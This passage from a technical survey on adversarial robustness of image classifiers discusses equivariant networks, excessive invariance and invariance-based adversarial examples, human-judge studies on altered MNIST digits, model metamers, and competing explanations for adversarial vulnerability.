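Wang and colleagues' second theorem divides a perturbation into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it, and states that the network's gradient changes little along the orbit but may change a lot in other directions. The rotation layers in their experiments use only quarter-turns, so the orbit of an image has at most four separate members. No small perturbation moves along such an orbit, so the theorem does not restrict the attacker. They concede that the first theorem fails for changes of scale, which do not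 preserve distances, and argue less formally that averaging over several scales smooths the gradients.

The experiments used networks with 4 or 10 convolutional layers. In the main design, the first layer has parallel branches, one of them ordinary, one equivariant to quarter-turns and one that processes the image at several sizes. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 under projected gradient descent were:

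| First layer | Changes of up to 0.01 | Changes of up to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.5% | Below 1% |
| With scale branch | 21.3% | 1.4% |
| With rotation branch | 24.7% | 3.8% |
| With both | 29.6% | 6.0% |

The extra branches also give the network more features. A second ordinary branch would have been a useful control, but none of the compared designs had one.

They also built a 10-layer network for CIFAR-10 in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter-turns. The table compares it with an ordinary network trained on adversarially perturbed images.

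| Largest change per pixel | Equivariant, one gradient step | Equivariant, projected gradient descent | Trained on attacks, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.03 | 67.1% | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 60.2% | 37.8% | 42.1% |

If these figures are right, symmetry alone gives nearly as much protection as adversarial training. The equivariant network would even be more robust than the adversarially trained VGG16 of Kamath and colleagues, which had 43% to 45% accuracy against changes of 0.031. The networks differ, but Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network also scored about 10 percentage points higher than this VGG16, so Wang and colleagues may have used a weaker attack.

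They used only the one-step attack and projected gradient descent, and did not report how many steps projected gradient descent took. The number matters because, when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, going from one step to several reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 37.8%, and more steps might reduce it further. The attack was not completely blocked, because accuracy fell to 12.5% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

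Gradient attacks can also fail because the gradients are uninformative, as happened with the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues re-tested. Tramèr and Boneh found the same problem in a network trained against three kinds of norm-bounded attack on MNIST. The network appeared to resist gradient attacks in two of the norms, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. A gradient-free attack on the equivariant networks, or one with hundreds of steps on rescaled scores, would be a much stricter test. CLEVER cannot replace such a test because it relies on the same gradients and would overestimate the safe radius if they were misleadingly small.

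Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory. They attacked images from CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise, fog and other damage. With changes of up to 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network, 13.6% for the one with a rotation branch, and 3.0% for the one with both branches, which had been the most robust on undamaged images. Two other designs, which applied the equivariant layers in sequence or combined the branches with learned weights, also did worse than the ordinary network. All of these networks except the ordinary one contain equivariant layers, so the way the layers are combined seems to matter at least as much as the symmetry.

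The earlier results of Dumont and colleagues and of Kamath and colleagues on networks equivariant to quarter-turns are less favourable. The margin calculation suggests that quarter-turns should not greatly help or harm a linear classifier. A white dot away from the centre has only four possible positions under quarter-turns, so four equal weights of ½ give a margin of 1. This is half the margin for a dot that never moves, but unlike the margin under shifts, it does not keep shrinking as the image grows.

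## When a model is invariant to changes that alter the true label

Building in shift invariance can bring the decision boundary so close to an image that a tiny change makes a correct prediction wrong. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its prediction when the true label changes. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, a model that still outputs 3 is excessively invariant. Tests of norm-bounded robustness can't detect this failure because they count an unchanged prediction as a success even if the true label has changed.

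### Two definitions

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined invariance-based adversarial examples without any limit on distance. Write o(x) for the label a person would give, and G(x) for the output of the network or of one of its layers. An input x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

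If there is no limit on the distance between the inputs being compared, the same input can be an example of both kinds of failure. Suppose a network labels an odd-looking 8 as a 3. This is a sensitivity-based failure when compared with an ordinary 8 that the network gets right, because the prediction changed even though both images show an 8. It is an invariance-based failure when compared with an ordinary 3 that the network also labels 3, because the prediction stayed the same when the true label changed.

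Tramèr and colleagues narrowed the definition because they study only the final label. Without a distance limit, an attack on the final label is trivial, because the attacker can replace any 3 with an 8 from the test set that the network already mistakes for a 3. We would learn nothing from this beyond the network's ordinary error rate. Their definition therefore requires ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and requires x* to belong to a recognisable class, so turning a digit into noise does not count.

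The unbounded definition is still informative when G is a whole vector of scores, because matching all 1,000 scores of an ImageNet classifier is a much stricter condition than matching its top label.

### Finding out what a classifier discards

Most networks lose information from layer to layer, which makes it hard to find which inputs produce the same output. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this by building a classifier from a network F in which every step is reversible. F turns an image with d pixel values into d outputs. With C classes, the first C outputs are the class scores, z_s. The classifier does not use the other d − C outputs, z_n. Because F is reversible, two different images with the same class scores must differ in z_n.

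They then took z_s from one image and z_n from another, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The result has the same scores as the first image. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), where the first output is the score and its sign is the predicted label. Suppose the true label is the sign of x₂, and x₁ usually has the same sign. The input (3, 1) has outputs (4, 2), and the input (−1, −7) has outputs (−8, 6). Combining the first input's score, 4, with the second input's discarded value, 6, and inverting F gives the input (5, −1). The score is still 4, but x₂ is now negative, so the true label has changed.

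On ImageNet, the reversible network had an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50. The combined images looked like the ones that supplied z_n, even though all 1,000 scores came from a different image. A gradient search found similar, approximate matches for an ordinary ResNet152, so reversibility is not the cause of this invariance.

As with the ellipsoid classifier for the concentric spheres, high test accuracy does not rule out such failures. Suppose another classifier for the spheres calculates a point's distance from the origin without the last coordinate and puts its boundary at 1.15. In 500 dimensions, it misclassifies a point on the outer sphere only if the last coordinate's absolute value is above 0.61, which is more than ten standard deviations. But changing the last coordinate of an inner point from 0 to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere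 without changing the output. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind made no errors on random test points.

### A training objective that penalises discarded information

Ordinary training rewards a network for putting enough information about the label into its scores. If an image contains several clues to its label, the network can use one and discard the rest. On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the discarded values z_n alone. Its test error was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the original classifier.

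Their remedy uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Because F is reversible, its outputs contain everything the image x reveals about the label y, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The data fix the left-hand side. If training pushes I(y; z_n) to zero, the information about the label has to go into the scores. They therefore train a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to make it fail. Let p_s and p_n be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the right label. The network minimises, and the second classifier maximises, the average of

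−log p_s + log p_n.

A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent.

Their theorem concerns inputs from a changed distribution. They assume that z_n contains no information about the label in training, that the change adds none, and that z_n doesn't make z_s more informative. Their proof shows that z_s then contains all the information the changed inputs contain about the label. The theorem is stated differently, with z_s keeping all the information the original inputs contain about the label. This doesn't follow, because the change might destroy some of that information.

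The new objective left the MNIST error at 0.38% and raised the error of the classifier on z_n to 27.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that most of the label information is gone from z_n. But the classifier could still predict the label from z_n for 72% of the images, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten digits, so the theorem's first assumption did not hold. The combined images improved, because replacing z_n now changed a digit's style but not its identity.

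In another test, they added an easy clue to the training digits and took it away at test time. One version encoded the class in the position of a single pixel. Another gave each class its own background texture, which they shuffled for the test. The error rates were:

| Change at test time | ResNet, ordinary training | Reversible network, ordinary training | Reversible network, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
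| Pixel removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures shuffled | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

With the network held fixed, the new objective reduced the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. An error rate of 35% is very high for digits that are otherwise easy to classify, so the network still depended heavily on the planted clue.

### Why robustness within a ball can require mistakes

Excessive invariance can also come from training against norm-bounded attacks. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is nearly invisible because it is spread over 150,528 pixel values, changing each by only about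 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Take an image x for which the distance is misaligned. Let x₂ be the closest image with a different true label, at distance ε*. Because of the misalignment, there is also an image x₁ of the same class as x that is further away than ε*. Now suppose we train a model to be robust within radius ε:

- If ε is smaller than ε*, the guarantee does not reach x₁, so the model may misclassify it.
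- If ε is at least ε*, the ball contains x₂, so a robust model must give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

A large radius forces an error, while a small one only allows an error at x₁, which other methods may prevent. For instance, if x₁ is a shifted copy of x, a shift-invariant model that labels x correctly also labels x₁ correctly, however small ε is. Norm-bounded robustness alone therefore can't prevent both failures, but the argument doesn't rule out a model that avoids both.

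A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance for handwritten digits, we could classify every image using only ten labelled examples, one for each digit. Every new image would be closer to the example of its own class than to the other nine, so copying the nearest example's label would always be right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

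The proof concerns perfect alignment, so an imperfectly aligned distance can still be better than the pixel norms. For example, Schuchardt and colleagues measure the distance between inputs after aligning them as closely as possible, which removes one source of misalignment.

### How a dataset can reward too much robustness

A network can be robust at a radius large enough to change true labels and still do well on a test set, because datasets leave out most of the images that people could label. For a network to be robust at radius ε on its training images, the balls of that radius around images of different classes must not overlap. In the l∞ norm, this means two such images must differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, and two digits of different classes nearly always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so robustness on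 the training images is possible at almost any radius below 0.5.

A classifier can round every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before it classifies an image. If the original image has only black and white pixels, changing each pixel by less than 0.5 doesn't affect the rounded image. But dimming an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and drawing a new one at 0.4 can make people see a different digit. Rounding removes both changes, so the classifier's output stays the same.

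Tramèr and colleagues study this kind of invariance with a constructed task. A hidden variable z is 1 or −1, and x₁ = z/2. The true label is the sign of x₁, so an l∞ change of more than 0.5 can alter it. A second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. Among all the inputs a person could label, k is large and x₂ barely predicts the label. With k = 100, for example, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues assume that people who assemble a dataset remove unusual inputs, which makes irrelevant features more predictive. A smaller k represents this effect. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the true label 95.5% of the time.

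On this cleaned dataset, a classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is right 95.5% of the time, apart from labelling errors. No change of up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₂, so the classifier's measured robust accuracy is just as high. But an attacker can change x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which alters the true label and not the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ overly robust. They suggest that MNIST has one too, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count should reveal little about whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in the dataset and is robust to changes of 0.4 per pixel.

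The task also includes d weak clues, each with a mean of z/√d. Tramèr and colleagues state that the most accurate classifier relies on these clues and is therefore vulnerable to changes of order 1/√d. This doesn't follow from the task as they describe it. x₁ gives the true label exactly and the labelling errors are random, so the most accurate classifier can use x₁ alone. Their claim is more plausible if x₁ is hard to learn, a variant they mention.

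Augmentation can prevent excessive robustness if the designer knows which clues are irrelevant. Randomising x₂ in the training data forces the classifier to use x₁, so it can't be robust beyond 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues tested augmentation on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting the training digits before adding adversarial perturbations. Robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, and the networks agreed with people more often about digits with altered labels. But networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than a network with no defence.

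### The study with human judges

To find such digits, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that altered 100 random MNIST test images. For each one, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other classes to find a close match. Under an l∞ bound, it moved every pixel towards the match as far as the bound allowed. For the l0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, it tried to keep only the groups of changes that altered the digit. Successful l0 attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand.

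Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Success rate, automated | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| l∞, up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |
| l0 | 55% | Not reported |

They checked how often several models' predictions matched the new human label on the successful automated attacks. The table compares this with the usual robust accuracy, which treats the original label as still correct. ABS and Binary-ABS are published defences for MNIST.

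| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two models with high robust accuracy at 0.3 never predicted the new label that people gave. Every defended model did worse than the undefended one, though the percentages are rough because there were only 21 successful images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Even the undefended model missed the new label on two thirds of the images at 0.3.

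A defence by Huan Zhang and colleagues has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images with changes of that size, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human judges' labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, its predictions matched the judges' labels 12% of the time. The 63% and 12% equal the shares of images on which people did not settle on a new label, as expected from a model that almost never changes its prediction.

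The proof is valid, and the predictions did stay the same, as it guarantees. The mistake is to treat this as a guarantee that the predictions are correct. Certificates for Gaussian processes have the same limitation, because they also bound only the change in the model's output.

### Was the radius simply too large?

One might object that this trade-off is not fundamental, because the benchmark should use a smaller radius if people see a different digit after changes of 0.4. The hand-made images support this objection, since the success rate fell from 88% to 26% when the limit was lowered from 0.4 to 0.3.

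Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against l∞ attacks with radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius increased, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched human labels less often. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

Excessive invariance also extended to larger perturbations than robustness did. A network trained at a radius of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of 6% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4. Yet it was more likely than an undefended network to miss changes of those sizes that altered the true label.

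A smaller radius thus reduces the problem on MNIST without removing it. However, the altered digits were always 0.3 or 0.4 away from the originals, so the experiment doesn't show that true labels change within 0.1. The geometric argument therefore doesn't explain why training at 0.1 has this effect. Perhaps such training makes the network rely more on features like the number of bright pixels.

There is less evidence for natural photographs. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and they warn that some defences aim for 32/255. They did not study photographs themselves, and they argued in 2020 that the trade-off was not yet visible there because no one could train robust enough networks.

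### Metamers

Vision scientists study a similar problem with metamers, which *MAME* describes as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. To find out what a network ignores, researchers can synthesise an image that produces the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural photograph, then ask people what the synthesised image shows. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. According to *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), metamers from the top layers of standard networks were unintelligible to people and to other networks, while those from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise.

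An unintelligible image has no new label, so it isn't an invariance-based adversarial example in the norm-bounded sense. But it shows that the layer is invariant to changes that matter to people.

Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network's invariances more human-like, although it made them worse on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a similar contrast with earlier work, which found that robust networks rarely give nearly equal scores to images with different true labels. They reply that their own result concerns final labels and bounded changes. Both findings can be true. Training against attacks forces the network's label to stay constant in a ball around each image, which is harmful if the true label changes inside the ball. But it can still improve the features the network uses to compare images that are much further apart.

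Tausani and colleagues explored larger changes with Stretch-and-Squeeze. This method starts from a reference image that strongly activates one unit, such as the output for "cup". An evolutionary search looks for images that activate the unit equally strongly but differ as much as possible from the reference, either in pixels or in the activations of an inner layer. Reversing the two goals gives adversarial examples, which stay close to the reference but change the unit's activation as much as possible.

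On 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, the search in pixel space gave these averages:

| Type of image | l2 distance from the reference | Fall in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 72 | 111% |
| Invariant | 271 | 34% |

Each image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so these distances correspond to typical changes of about 0.19 and 0.70 per value. The adversarial changes were therefore clearly visible, and the activation was still a third lower for the "invariant" images.

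They then asked 25 people to sort invariant images into 12 classes. People recognised images from the adversarially trained network more easily than those from a standard one. The gap narrowed for images that differed from the reference mainly in deeper layers, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. Images from a network trained against l∞ attacks did not become harder to recognise in this way, at least when other networks did the sorting. Adversarial training therefore does not make all of a network's invariances more human-like, and its effect depends on the norm used in training.

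The method uses the same search for both failures, but this does not show that they have the same cause, because one can reverse the two goals for any network, whatever makes it fail.

### One cause or several

The huge set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class, which Salvatore and colleagues blame for adversarial examples, could account for both failures. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of the class passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio

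(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.04.

For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, it was about 10. Most of the samples looked like noise, so the network keeps a confident label through changes that destroy the object, which is excessive invariance in a broad sense. The number of dimensions also affects how close the set comes to a random image. Two random pixel values between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. A flat set with d dimensions cannot reduce the distance in the other 3,072 − d directions, which contribute (3,072 − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. This contribution is about 510 for d = 10 and 2 for d = 3,060.

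Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from those sets. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. A few of their samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but only for the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions.

This account predicts that robustness and human-like invariance improve together, which agrees with the metamer studies. The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the sampling stops as soon as the probability reaches 0.9. If that takes only a tiny change, the samples are still almost the random noise they started from, which fills nearly every dimension, so the measured dimension is not independent of the distance it is supposed to explain. Second, robust networks typically give correctly classified images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 covers a smaller part of the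 inputs they assign to a class.

The account is also consistent with the MNIST study, because a network can classify fewer noise images as a 3 and still predict 3 when a faint stroke turns a 3 into a 5.

Another possible cause of both invariance-based and sensitivity-based examples is that networks rely on features that don't define the true label. Overly robust features lead to invariance-based examples. Non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change, lead to sensitivity-based examples. The weak pixels in Tramèr and Boneh's task are non-robust features.

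Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that non-robust features explain only some sensitivity-based examples. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and scored each attack by how much it changed the copies' average prediction. A score of 1 means the average prediction changed as much as it typically differs between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

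| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | Not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | Not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | Not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | Not reported | 3.5% |

Small attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploited bugs, while larger ones nearly always used features that the copies shared. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, images from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but images designed to fool only one network returned to their original label 86% of the time. Invariance to these transformations may therefore remove many bugs but prevent few attacks that use shared features.

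The two types also seem to need different remedies. A training method that favours weights that can change with little effect on the loss reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The change needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel under this method, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

Crawford and colleagues did not test changes that alter the true label, so their results are not direct evidence about excessive invariance. The results do count against explaining every failure by the choice of features, because that explanation fails even for some sensitivity-based examples.
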